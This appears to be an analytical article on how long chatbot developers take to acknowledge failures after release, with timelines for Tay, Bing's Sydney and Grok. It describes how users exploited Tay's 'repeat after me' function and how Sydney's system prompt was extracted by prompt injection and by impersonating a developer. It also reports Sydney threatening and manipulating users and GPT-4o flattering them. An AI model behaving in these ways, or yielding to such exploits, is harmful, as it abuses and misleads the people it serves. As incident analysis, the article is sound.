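# How long chatbot developers take to acknowledge failures found after public release: Tay, Sydney and Grok

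## The moments that are timed, and the lags between them

Companies test their chatbots before release, but some failures come to light only once large numbers of people use them. Someone complains, the complaint spreads, newspapers report it, and at some point the company says publicly that something went wrong. The acknowledgment lag is the time from the release to that first public statement. Comparing companies by their lags requires first deciding which events mark its start and end, because the same incident can have a lag of four hours or thirty-four, depending on the choice.

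Tay was an experimental chatbot from Microsoft's research arm and the business unit behind its Bing search engine. It went public on Twitter, GroupMe and Kik on Wednesday 23 March 2016. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft had designed it to imitate the way 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media.

Sydney was originally Microsoft's codename for a chat feature that the company began testing in India in late 2020, according to a spokesperson quoted in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023). The name carried over to that feature's successor, the chatbot in the new Bing, which ran on a model from OpenAI. Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview open only to chosen users, while everyone else could try sample queries and join a waitlist (Microsoft, 2023).

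Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *Announcing Grok*, dated 3 November 2023, xAI offered it to a limited number of people in the United States, again through a waitlist, and advertised its live access to the social network X, formerly Twitter. People now use Grok as a chat assistant and through the @grok account, which replies publicly to posts on X. xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026 and has called itself SpaceXAI since July of that year (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

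### Six moments

| Symbol | Moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | Release | People outside the company can first use the chatbot, or a changed version or feature of it |
| t1 | First report | A user makes the earliest dated complaint, in public or to the company, that describes the failure |
| t2 | Viral spread | A report of the failure reaches a mass audience |
| t3 | Awareness | Someone at the developer with power to act learns of the failure |
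| t4 | Acknowledgment | The developer first states publicly that the failure exists |
| t5 | Fix | A change stops the behaviour or sharply reduces it; a shutdown counts |

The acknowledgment lag is t4 − t0, and the report-to-acknowledgment lag is t4 − t1. The time the developer took to stop the behaviour after acknowledging it is t5 − t4.

Security researchers have long timed software flaws in much the same way. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) followed flaws from birth through discovery, disclosure, correction and publicity to "death". They treated a flaw as existing only once there was some chance that the software would be deployed, so they excluded anything that happened during internal development and testing. The same convention suits t0. The clock starts when customers can use the chatbot, even if only a few hundred have access in a trial. If it insults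 an employee who is testing it before then, the company has a defect to repair, but the clock has not started.

Public health research shows why t1 and t3 should be kept separate. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) timed 41 outbreaks and similar events in five countries. They noted when each event was first recorded in any system and when it was first reported to an authority responsible for acting on it. The median gap was zero days, but the longest was 24. A complaint on a company's support forum is likewise only a record. The company becomes aware of the problem when somebody who can change the product reads the complaint, which outsiders seldom see happen.

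So t3 usually has to come from the company's own account, if it gives one. Internal monitoring may not have caught the failure early. In 19 of the 36 real incidents in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in AI systems, no monitoring alert fired, and people found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to detection in that collection was 72 hours. That figure is closer to t3 − t0 than to an acknowledgment lag, though which moment counts as detection is disputed.

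Viral spread needs a working definition because "a mass audience" has no natural threshold. Arbaugh and colleagues described publicity as the point where a flaw becomes known on a large scale because its disclosure has got out of control, but that description doesn't give a date. The first coverage in a large news outlet can be dated, and so can a jump in the number of posts about the failure, if someone has measured one. If both dates exist, t2 is the earlier one. A search may miss the earliest article, so a t2 taken from the press means "no later than" that date.

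*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, a study of how fast health systems detect outbreaks, also dates each moment by the earliest of several possible signs. Its lists of signs overlap, so an announcement by a local official can date both the discovery of an outbreak and the first public communication about it. The chatbot moments can also coincide. If a company announces a failure and switches the product off in the same minute, t5 − t4 is zero.

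### When the clock restarts

A chatbot that people have used for years can develop a new failure overnight if its developer changes the underlying model, adds a feature or edits the system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before any user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes those given to the company's chatbot, Claude, at the start of every conversation. They supply current information, such as the names of Anthropic's models, and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises them periodically while Claude is in use. It publishes one version for each current model but also uses others that it does not publish, so an outsider cannot always tell when the instructions changed.

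When a change made after release produced the failure, t0 is the moment at which someone outside the company could first use the changed version. This matters most for Grok. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that Gizmodo quotes, xAI traced this to a change made to the prompt of the bot on X at about 3:15 am on 14 May. (The company wrote "PST", but California is on daylight time in May, so the time could be off by an hour.) Newsday (2025) reported that the statement came late on Thursday 15 May. The acknowledgment lag is under two days if counted from the change, but 559 days if counted from Grok's first release in November 2023. As far as anyone has shown, there was no such failure to acknowledge for nearly all of those 559 days.

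The rule is open to abuse. Developers update their chatbots so often that if every update reset t0, the measured lag would never be long. An update therefore moves t0 only if it produced the failure. If users had complained of the same behaviour before the update, t0 stays at the earlier release. The company usually identifies the change that produced the failure, and a later t0 makes its response look faster. Where nobody can identify the change, it seems safer to give t0 as a range, from the last known release of the affected product to the first report.

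An update with a known date may still have no exact starting time. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users and to encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) dates the update to 25 April, but the rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and a small number of users had tried the model before that in a comparison test. Strictly, t0 is the first of those users' sessions. OpenAI gave no date for that session, so t0 can only be placed no later than 24 April.

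The fix is also hard to date. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it described as a quick way to mitigate much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. t5 could be Sunday or Tuesday, depending on how much the new prompt achieved, and the evidence for that is mainly OpenAI's own account.

### The order can vary

The numbering from t0 to t5 follows the order most people would expect, but real incidents depart from it. Arbaugh and colleagues argued that a software flaw's birth, discovery and disclosure must happen in that order, because each makes the next possible, but that correction and publicity can follow in any order. With chatbots, even the early moments can happen out of order.

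A developer may become aware of a failure before release. Before the April update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company weighed their remarks against good test results and went ahead. This doesn't quite meet the definition of awareness above, because no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy. If one had flagged it to someone who could stop the launch, t3 would have come before t0.

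The first report of a failure can also come before the release that made it famous. On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted some hostile replies from Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Mollman found them similar to the replies that unsettled users of the new Bing the following February. Measured from the release on 7 February 2023, the lag to this first report (t1 − t0) is −76 days.

An acknowledgment may come before publicity peaks, and may help cause the peak, since a company's admission is news. Fortune (2025) covered ChatGPT's flattery the day after OpenAI published a blog post about the rollback, and led with that post. Because t2 marks the first large coverage rather than its peak, a developer can acknowledge a failure after t2 and still reach most people before they hear of it from anyone else.

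Lastly, a developer may fix a failure before explaining it. Grok's mentions of "white genocide" stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI left reporters' questions unanswered for more than a day before it posted its explanation. In that incident, t5 − t4 is negative because users stopped encountering the failure before the company admitted it had happened.

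### One invented incident, several lags

Suppose a company releases a new version of its chatbot at 09:00 UTC on a Monday. At 13:00 a user posts a screenshot in which the chatbot threatens her. At 21:00 an engineer with authority to withdraw the new version sees the post and decides to wait until morning. A national newspaper runs the story at 15:00 on Tuesday. The company publishes a statement at 19:00 that evening and restores the old version at 09:00 on Wednesday. The times t0 to t5 are therefore 0, 4, 30, 12, 34 and 48 hours after release. They are out of order because awareness (t3) came before viral spread (t2).

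| From | To | Difference | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Acknowledgment | t4 − t0 | 34 |
| First report | Acknowledgment | t4 − t1 | 30 |
| Awareness | Acknowledgment | t4 − t3 | 22 |
| Viral spread | Acknowledgment | t4 − t2 | 4 |
| Acknowledgment | Fix | t5 − t4 | 14 |

The company's press office could truthfully say that it responded within four hours of the story, although the user who complained waited 30 hours. The 22 hours in which the company knew about the failure but said nothing are probably the most damaging to it, and outsiders are least likely to learn about them. If the chatbot had first gone public exactly 365 days before the update, mistakenly counting from that date would give a lag of 8,794 hours.

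Published records of AI incidents seldom separate these moments. Databases usually file an incident under the date of a report, which can trail the event by days to months, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Of the 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of what companies disclose about AI risk, only 4,276 could be dated by the start of the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission distinguishes an incident's start date, end date and date of detection, though it is unsettled how exact these dates must be. None of the three is the date a company told the public, so acknowledgment lags have to be worked out for each incident from dated posts, company statements and press reports.

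### What the lag bounds

Schneier (2000) called the time during which a software flaw can do damage its "window of exposure". The window closes when a patch exists and users have installed it. Installation can take years. In one case that Arbaugh and colleagues traced, intruders were still exploiting a flaw in web-server software more than two years after a correction came out. Chatbots such as Bing's and Grok run on machines the developer controls, so users have nothing to install, and the developer can end a failure for everybody within hours or about a day.

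Until the developer says something, a person who encounters the failure cannot easily tell a known fault from a fluke or a forged screenshot. When the AI researcher Gary Marcus came across the November 2022 complaint about Sydney three months later, he first thought it was a hoax. Schneier (2000) similarly wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that between a flaw's discovery and its announcement, few people know of the flaw and nobody knows to defend against it.

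The lags give upper and lower limits on how long users could encounter a failure that the developer had not admitted. The upper limit runs from t0, the earliest that users could encounter the failure, to t4 or t5, whichever comes first. The lower limit runs to the same end point from t1, when the first report shows that at least one user had encountered it, provided the behaviour persisted in between. In the invented incident, the period lasted between 30 and 34 hours. For Grok in May 2025, the fix ended the period within hours, so the acknowledgment lag of nearly two days is a valid but loose upper limit. For Sydney, the lower limit has to start from the first complaint about the version released in February, because the complaint of November 2022 concerned an earlier version. The limits don't measure how many people were exposed, which also depends on whether the product had a waitlist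 or was open to anybody.

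## Tay, March 2016: sixteen hours on an open platform

Anyone on Twitter could write to Tay as soon as it launched, and its tweets were public, so users and journalists left a timestamped record in posts and articles. Microsoft switched it off after 16 hours and 6 minutes without mentioning a failure, then gave its explanations over the next two days.

Accounts of those hours use several time zones, often without naming them. All times below are in Eastern Daylight Time (EDT), four hours behind UTC. Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, was three hours behind EDT.

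### From the first tweet to the apology

Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 am on Wednesday 23 March, according to *Tay AI* on Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) gives the time as 1:14 pm, which is consistent with the Nigerian site using Lagos time, five hours ahead of New York. Twitter post IDs encode the time of posting, and the ID in Know Your Meme's link to the tweet decodes to 8:14:39 am EDT.

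A post telling users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, that Tay existed probably appeared around 2 pm EDT, almost six hours after Tay went online. Know Your Meme gives the time as "around 2 pm (E.S.T.)", which is strictly 3 pm EDT, but Americans often write EST all year round. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who investigated the failure on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), dated the first thread to 11:00 am. Thomas gave no time zone but labelled several later updates PDT, and 11 am PDT is 2 pm EDT. The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with the bot.

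If Thomas's other times are also Pacific, a user discovered at about 7:50 pm that Tay would copy whatever text followed "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The earliest complaint with a firm time, again taken from the number in a link, came at 9:31 pm from the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse. Quinn posted a screenshot of an insult from Tay and remarked that it had taken only hours to ruin the bot. There were probably earlier complaints. People on 4chan had been sharing Tay's answers since the afternoon, but they were enjoying them rather than complaining.

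Tay signed off at 12:20 am on Thursday 24 March, which was 9:20 pm on Wednesday in Redmond. Its last tweet was a cheerful goodnight about humans needing sleep, with no hint of a fault. By then the bot had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about 100 a minute over 16 hours.

The Verge had published its article by 6:50 am on Thursday, when its editors updated it to mention that Microsoft was deleting tweets. This is the earliest coverage of the failure with a firm time, so viral spread began by then at the latest. Visibrain's *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft’s racist chatbot disaster* (2016) reports 133,160 tweets about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon. That total doesn't show when sharing jumped, but the five most-shared links led to news outlets, among them The Verge and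 Business Insider, whose articles already described Tay as offline. Much of the sharing therefore probably happened after the shutdown.

Microsoft's first statement was an email to Business Insider. In an early version of the site's story, *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets*, Tay was already offline and Microsoft had not yet answered a request for comment. A later version, *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016), included the statement, in which Microsoft conceded that some of Tay's responses were "inappropriate", linked them to the way some people were talking to it, and promised adjustments. The Verge added the statement to its own article at 10:52 am, before 8 am in Redmond. Microsoft probably sent it after The Verge's 6:50 am update.

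Microsoft issued a second statement that day, and *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) had quoted it by 2:17 pm, probably Eastern time. In the text published in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, Microsoft said it had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users" to make Tay respond inappropriately and had taken Tay offline as a result.

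Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized on Friday 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Fortune (2016) had covered the apology by 8:12 pm. Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing that the bot could be abused. He also blamed an attack that exploited a vulnerability in the bot, but did not identify the vulnerability.

| Time (EDT) | Event | Time since release |
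|---|---|---|
| Wed, 8:14 am | First tweet (release) | 0 |
| Wed, about 2 pm | First 4chan thread | 5 h 45 min |
| Wed, about 7:50 pm | A user discovers "repeat after me" | 11 h 35 min |
| Wed, 9:31 pm | Quinn's complaint (first report with a firm time) | 13 h 17 min |
| Thu, 12:20 am | Sign-off (fix) | 16 h 6 min |
| Thu, by 6:50 am | Press coverage of the failure (viral spread) | At most 22 h 35 min |
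| Thu, by 10:52 am | First statement (acknowledgment) | At most 26 h 37 min |
| Thu, by 2:17 pm | Second statement | At most 30 h 2 min |
| Fri, by 8:12 pm | Lee's apology | At most 59 h 57 min |

### Deletions and the date of awareness

The deletion of an offensive tweet is a sign that someone at Microsoft had noticed it, though it also destroys part of the record. On Thursday morning the deletions came before any statement, since Business Insider reported them while it was still waiting for Microsoft's reply. The Washington Post noted in *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) that one of the best-known tweets disappeared that morning while its staff were writing the story.

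It is less clear whether Microsoft had started deleting tweets on Wednesday. Know Your Meme, citing a site called SocialHax, reported that the company removed racist tweets and altered the bot "throughout the day", but The Verge reported that the clean-up began on Thursday morning. The Verge's account is closer to the event, though its reporters may not have noticed earlier deletions.

Tay's replies about Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in video games that had led to the harassment of Quinn and others, may be another sign that Microsoft had noticed the problem before the shutdown. Users spent some time on Wednesday trying to get Tay to support Gamergate, and one reply seemed to do so. Later Tay sent several people almost identical replies condemning it. The Washington Post inferred that Tay's team, which included editorial staff, had begun to intervene. That's plausible, but Microsoft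 could also have written the condemnations before release. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions prepared responses on other sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold in 2014.

The second statement gives a tighter limit. If Microsoft took Tay offline because it had learned of the abuse, it knew by 12:20 am on Thursday. The company's own wording, "within the first 24 hours", would allow any time up to 8:14 am.

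In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) asked whether Microsoft had reacted to the offensive tweets or to the outcry about them. Tay went offline before the earliest press coverage with a firm time, so newspapers probably didn't force the decision. Users may have forced it, because Quinn's complaint came almost three hours before the shutdown. Lee did not say who at Microsoft first saw the problem, or how.

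### The lags

| From | To | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Release | First statement | 22.6 to 26.6 |
| Quinn's complaint | First statement | 9.3 to 13.3 |
| Awareness (shutdown at the latest) | First statement | At least 6.5 |
| First statement | Shutdown | −10.5 to −6.5 |
| Shutdown | Lee's apology | 24 to 44 |

These ranges assume that the first statement came after 6:50 am on Thursday. It certainly came after the shutdown, so the strict minimum for the acknowledgment lag is 16.1 hours. If the screenshots on 4chan count as the first report, the report-to-acknowledgment lag could be as long as 20.9 hours, which is longer than the range in the table.

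Microsoft fixed the failure well before admitting to it, so people could encounter it for at most 16 hours and 6 minutes. They could encounter it for at least 2 hours and 49 minutes, counting from Quinn's complaint, or for more than ten hours if the first screenshots on 4chan already showed offensive replies.

### How the failure arose

The simplest way to make Tay post something offensive was to dictate it. Davi Ottenheimer described the steps in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016). A user told Tay to repeat after them, Tay agreed, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted it. The user could then share a screenshot of only Tay's last post, as if the bot had come up with the words. A picture game had the same weakness. Tay would circle a face in a photograph and post a message over it, and BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* showed the results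 when users sent it Hitler's face.

Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive messages. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Nobody in that conversation had asked it to repeat anything. The Verge also found two contradictory tweets about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, that users had not dictated. One called Jenner a hero and the other denied that Jenner was a real woman. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) recounts that Tay made an abusive remark about Taylor Swift to an MIT Technology Review reporter on Wednesday, after the reporter had done little to provoke it.

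Many people thought Tay had learned such language from the people who abused it. Microsoft had advertised the bot as getting smarter the more people talked to it, and the company's first statement also referred to learning. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) also said that Tay had absorbed some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, citing the Gervais reply as its example.

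The evidence for this is thin. Ottenheimer examined tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that dictation had almost always caused the objectionable ones. Thomas wrote on Exploring Possibility Space that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and come out again in other conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after searching for examples. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary product of software that generates sentences from a large body of text and sometimes combines the pieces badly. Microsoft had built Tay with public data and material from comedians, so an association between Hitler and atheism could have been there before release.

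Neither Ottenheimer nor Thomas had access to Tay's code, and their reading of the tweets can't rule out some learning during the day. Their reading does make "repeat after me" the best-supported cause of the worst tweets. But if instructions for using the function reached 4chan only at about 7:55 pm, the offensive answers people got in the afternoon mostly had some other cause. Blocking the function that evening would have removed the most extreme output but left replies like the one about Gervais.

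### What Microsoft had tested, and XiaoIce

According to Microsoft's apology, the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". This describes testing for people who wanted a pleasant conversation, and leaves open how much effort went into testing with people who wanted an unpleasant one. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but conceded that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

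Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity and similar things, but no safeguards against users who set out to corrupt it. Some reporters thought it had no filters at all. In an exchange that BuzzFeed reproduced, however, Tay declined to comment when a user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark. The user then switched to "repeat after me", and whatever had stopped Tay from answering evidently didn't apply to dictated text.

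Microsoft's confidence came partly from XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. Lee said it had about 40 million users. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cited 20 million registered users, mainly on the social platforms Weibo and WeChat. XiaoIce could tell jokes and recite poetry, and people turned to it after breakups. Neff and Nagy described Tay as a product of the same technology, and BuzzFeed noted that Microsoft had seen nothing like Tay's collapse with its bots in China or Japan.

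Two differences between the countries may explain why. Neff and Nagy pointed out that the Chinese networks on which people used XiaoIce were less public than Twitter. An offensive reply that few people would see in a private chat could bring a Twitter user thousands of readers. The other difference is censorship. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suggested that strict controls on speech, and the caution they teach users, might have protected the bot. Bright argued that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the censors would delete the messages.

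Bright offered this as an intuition, and no one could test it by comparing two bots that also differed in language, audience and age. Either explanation would make XiaoIce's record weak evidence about Twitter, because its millions of conversations had shown only how the technology behaved when few users had both the wish and the freedom to abuse it in public. Lee's account suggests that Microsoft was instead asking whether such a bot would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture.

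### A coordinated attack, or a foreseeable one?

Microsoft described what users had done in increasingly harsh terms. On Thursday morning it referred to some people's "interactions" with Tay, later that day to a "coordinated effort", and by Friday to a "coordinated attack".

Users on 4chan compared results in a thread about the bot and shared the instructions for "repeat after me", and BuzzFeed found that people on a second forum, 8chan, had joined in. This coordination probably explains much of the volume and severity of the abuse on Wednesday evening. But Thomas read the threads and thought that 4chan's users were provoking Tay more or less at random, with no idea how it worked, until someone stumbled on the "repeat after me" function. Walker doubted that using the function needed any coordination, since one person could do it alone. An organized campaign also doesn't explain the reply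 that the MIT Technology Review reporter received.

Critics argued that Microsoft should have expected the abuse. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, recalled that Coca-Cola had launched a bot a year earlier that repeated messages from fans, and the publisher Gawker had got it to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Ingram also quoted the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who thought Microsoft could easily have added a list of forbidden terms or narrowed Tay's range of replies, or could have had people moderate Tay by hand for the first few days. Miller and colleagues, who had warned in 2008 and 2011 about software that learns from the public, held that such software always has vulnerabilities of this kind, so a developer should plan for behavior it can't predict.

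The two accounts are compatible, because an attack can be both coordinated and predictable. The critics have the stronger case on foreseeability, because the Coca-Cola incident involved the same weakness on the same platform and the trick required no technical skill. Their more general claim, that developers should expect the unexpected from learning software, is harder to apply here if Tay's worst tweets had little to do with learning. Tay's successor, Zo, also suggests that Microsoft could have restricted Tay. Microsoft released Zo within months, and according to IEEE Spectrum it shut down conversations about politics and religion.

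Miller and colleagues regarded human monitoring during the first 24 hours as the minimum professional standard, and argued that it would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive tweets. That would be true only if someone had approved each tweet before it appeared. At 99 tweets a minute, this would have taken about nine people working nonstop if each tweet took five seconds to check, and more people at busy times. Microsoft could have afforded that, but Tay would have replied more slowly, as Azhar acknowledged. Reading a sample of tweets after they appeared would have been much cheaper. It would have let some abuse through but could well have brought the shutdown forward by hours.

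### The return of 30 March

Tay came back by accident a week later, probably at about 3 am EDT on Wednesday 30 March. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter* put the first tweets at around 8 am GMT, or 4 am EDT. But Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously*, published at 3:59 am, described the episode as already over and linked to a user's post from 3:22 am. Silicon UK probably meant British Summer Time, which had begun three days earlier and is an hour ahead of GMT.

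In a new failure, Tay began replying to its own tweets and sent the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. It also tweeted about smoking marijuana in front of the police. More than 200,000 people now followed the account, compared with about 50,000 on the day after its launch, so many more people could see this malfunction than the original one.

Microsoft told CNBC the same day that it had "inadvertently activated" the bot during testing. Thomas suspected that someone had hacked the account, because the new tweets looked so unlike the old ones, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*. But tweets from a test version stuck in a loop would also look different, without anyone hacking the account. By Thomas's count, Tay sent over 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before it stopped. Microsoft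 made the account private, and the episode was over within an hour of the first tweet.

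## Sydney, November 2022 to February 2023: a complaint that preceded the launch

The first known complaint about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot came eleven weeks before its launch as the new Bing, when a user in India reported on Microsoft's support forum that an early version was abusive. Hardly anyone noticed the report until the new Bing had made headlines for the same kind of behaviour. Microsoft acknowledged the problem eight days after the launch, which was twelve weeks after the complaint. Few of the events have a published hour, so the lags below are in whole days, by US dates.

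### The test in India

Outsiders could use a Bing chatbot well before 2023. Microsoft says its tests in India began in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023), drawing on The Verge, says public tests began in 2021 in a few countries. A reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter later linked to a forum thread, apparently from 2021, in which someone mentioned a Bing chatbot called Sydney.

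On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread on the forum titled *this AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, Gupta had told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it. The chatbot turned hostile and replied that its creator was away on a secret mission to stop Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it to Microsoft, it answered that nobody would listen or care. The software developer Simon Willison linked to the thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) and highlighted a reply in which the chatbot refused all feedback, saying it was "perfect and superior".

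Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed out, so Gupta's tone may have made matters worse. But the thread contained other examples. In an exchange dated 5 December, described in Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter, although Elon Musk had bought the company in October, and accused the user of spreading disinformation. A second user posted a reply in which the chatbot contrasted its merits with the user's faults and ended with "You are human, and I am bot." This user claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January.

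One person in the thread wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that the customer service representative who answered was not sure what the post meant and asked whether it concerned Bing. The confusion is easier to understand because most of the world had no chatbot in Bing at the time, and few people had used anything like one. Still, Microsoft had a written complaint, with examples, on a site it ran for that purpose, and the representative assigned to read it did not recognize the product.

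Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify the transcripts, but the November date is good evidence that they are genuine. Anyone inventing them then would have had to guess the manner that made Sydney famous in February. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

### Ten days in February

Microsoft began letting people into the preview on 7 February. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, posted the chatbot's system prompt, according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*. Liu had extracted it by prompt injection, typing a message that gets a model to ignore its standing instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained much the same text on 9 February by posing as an OpenAI developer.

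The first hostile exchange from the preview to spread widely took place on Sunday 12 February, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet, because the year was 2022. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced much of the argument that followed. The chatbot suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, said the user was wasting its time, and finally offered a button for the user to admit the mistake and apologize. Willison wrote that people had started getting access from the waitlist that week, which may be why examples accumulated from about the 12th rather than the 7th.

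On 13 February another Reddit user, mirobin, reported that the chatbot became very hostile when asked to look up articles about Liu's attack. Ars Technica reproduced the behaviour and wrote about it on the 14th. The New York Post covered the *Avatar* argument the same day, so the reports had begun to go viral by 14 February. On the 15th, The Verge called the chatbot an emotionally manipulative liar.

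Microsoft acknowledged the failure in a post on its Bing blog, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The body of the post has no date, but Microsoft wrote there that it had presented the new Bing "a little over a week ago" and listed lessons from the first seven days, so the post cannot be earlier than 14 February. It cannot be later than 17 February, because a notice of that date repeats a point that Microsoft had "mentioned recently" in the post. The usual date of 15 February fits best. If that date is right, Microsoft acknowledged the failure before the most famous article about it appeared. If the post went up on the 16th, every lag to acknowledgment below is a day longer.

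That article, by the technology columnist Kevin Roose, came out in The New York Times on Thursday 16 February. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot had told Roose that it wanted to be human and was in love with him, and had urged him to leave his marriage. The next day Microsoft capped the length of conversations.

| Date | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Nov 2022 | Gupta's complaint on the forum | −76 |
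| 7 Feb 2023 | Preview opens (release) | 0 |
| 8 Feb | Liu posts the system prompt | 1 |
| 12 Feb | *Avatar* argument (first report from the preview) | 5 |
| 14 Feb | Ars Technica and New York Post stories (viral spread) | 7 |
| 15 Feb, probably | "First week" post (acknowledgment) | 8 |
| 16 Feb | Roose's article | 9 |
| 17 Feb | Caps of 5 turns per session and 50 per day (fix) | 10 |
| 19 Feb | Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, denies earlier complaints | 12 |
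| 20 Feb | Gupta's thread resurfaces | 13 |
| 21 Feb | Caps rise to 6 and 60 | 14 |

### The leak, the factual errors and the hostility

Bing had at least three separate faults, and Microsoft took a different amount of time to respond to each. News stories that week often presented them as one scandal.

The system prompt instructed the chatbot to keep its rules confidential and not to disclose the name Sydney. Liu showed on 8 February that it would disclose both. The same day, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Sydney was an early prototype and that there hadn't been time to erase it from the system before launch. On 14 February, six days after Liu's post, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that the prompt was genuine.

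Microsoft's launch presentation itself contained factual errors. Dmitri Brereton checked its examples and found made-up figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts. His complaint that Bing had given a cordless vacuum cleaner a short cord did not hold up, and Willison, who had repeated it, apologized after finding that a corded version existed. In its "first week" post, Microsoft acknowledged trouble with live information such as sports scores. For figures from financial reports, it promised to quadruple the "grounding data", the retrieved text on which the model bases its answer. It did not mention that its own demonstration had contained such errors.

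| Fault | First dated report | Acknowledgment | Days from launch | Days from report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked system prompt | 8 Feb | 14 Feb | 7 | 6 |
| Factual errors | By 15 Feb | 15 Feb, probably | 8 | Unknown |
| Hostile replies | 12 Feb | 15 Feb, probably | 8 | 3 |

Merging these faults would distort the figures. Liu's post contained nothing hostile, but measuring from its date would make the lag between the report of hostility and its acknowledgment seven days instead of three.

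The faults contributed to one another. The *Avatar* argument began with a mistake about the year. Because Bing could search the web, it could find reports of the leak and react to them. When von Hagen asked on 14 February what it knew about him, it found his posts about its rules, called him a potential threat and said its rules were more important than not harming him. The chatbot also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s after the agency had published articles about Sydney.

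### Eight days, three days or eighty-four

| From | To acknowledgment (15 Feb) | To the turn caps (17 Feb) |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's complaint, 23 Nov | 84 days | 86 days |
| Launch, 7 Feb | 8 days | 10 days |
| *Avatar* argument, 12 Feb | 3 days | 5 days |
| First dated press coverage, 14 Feb | 1 day | 3 days |

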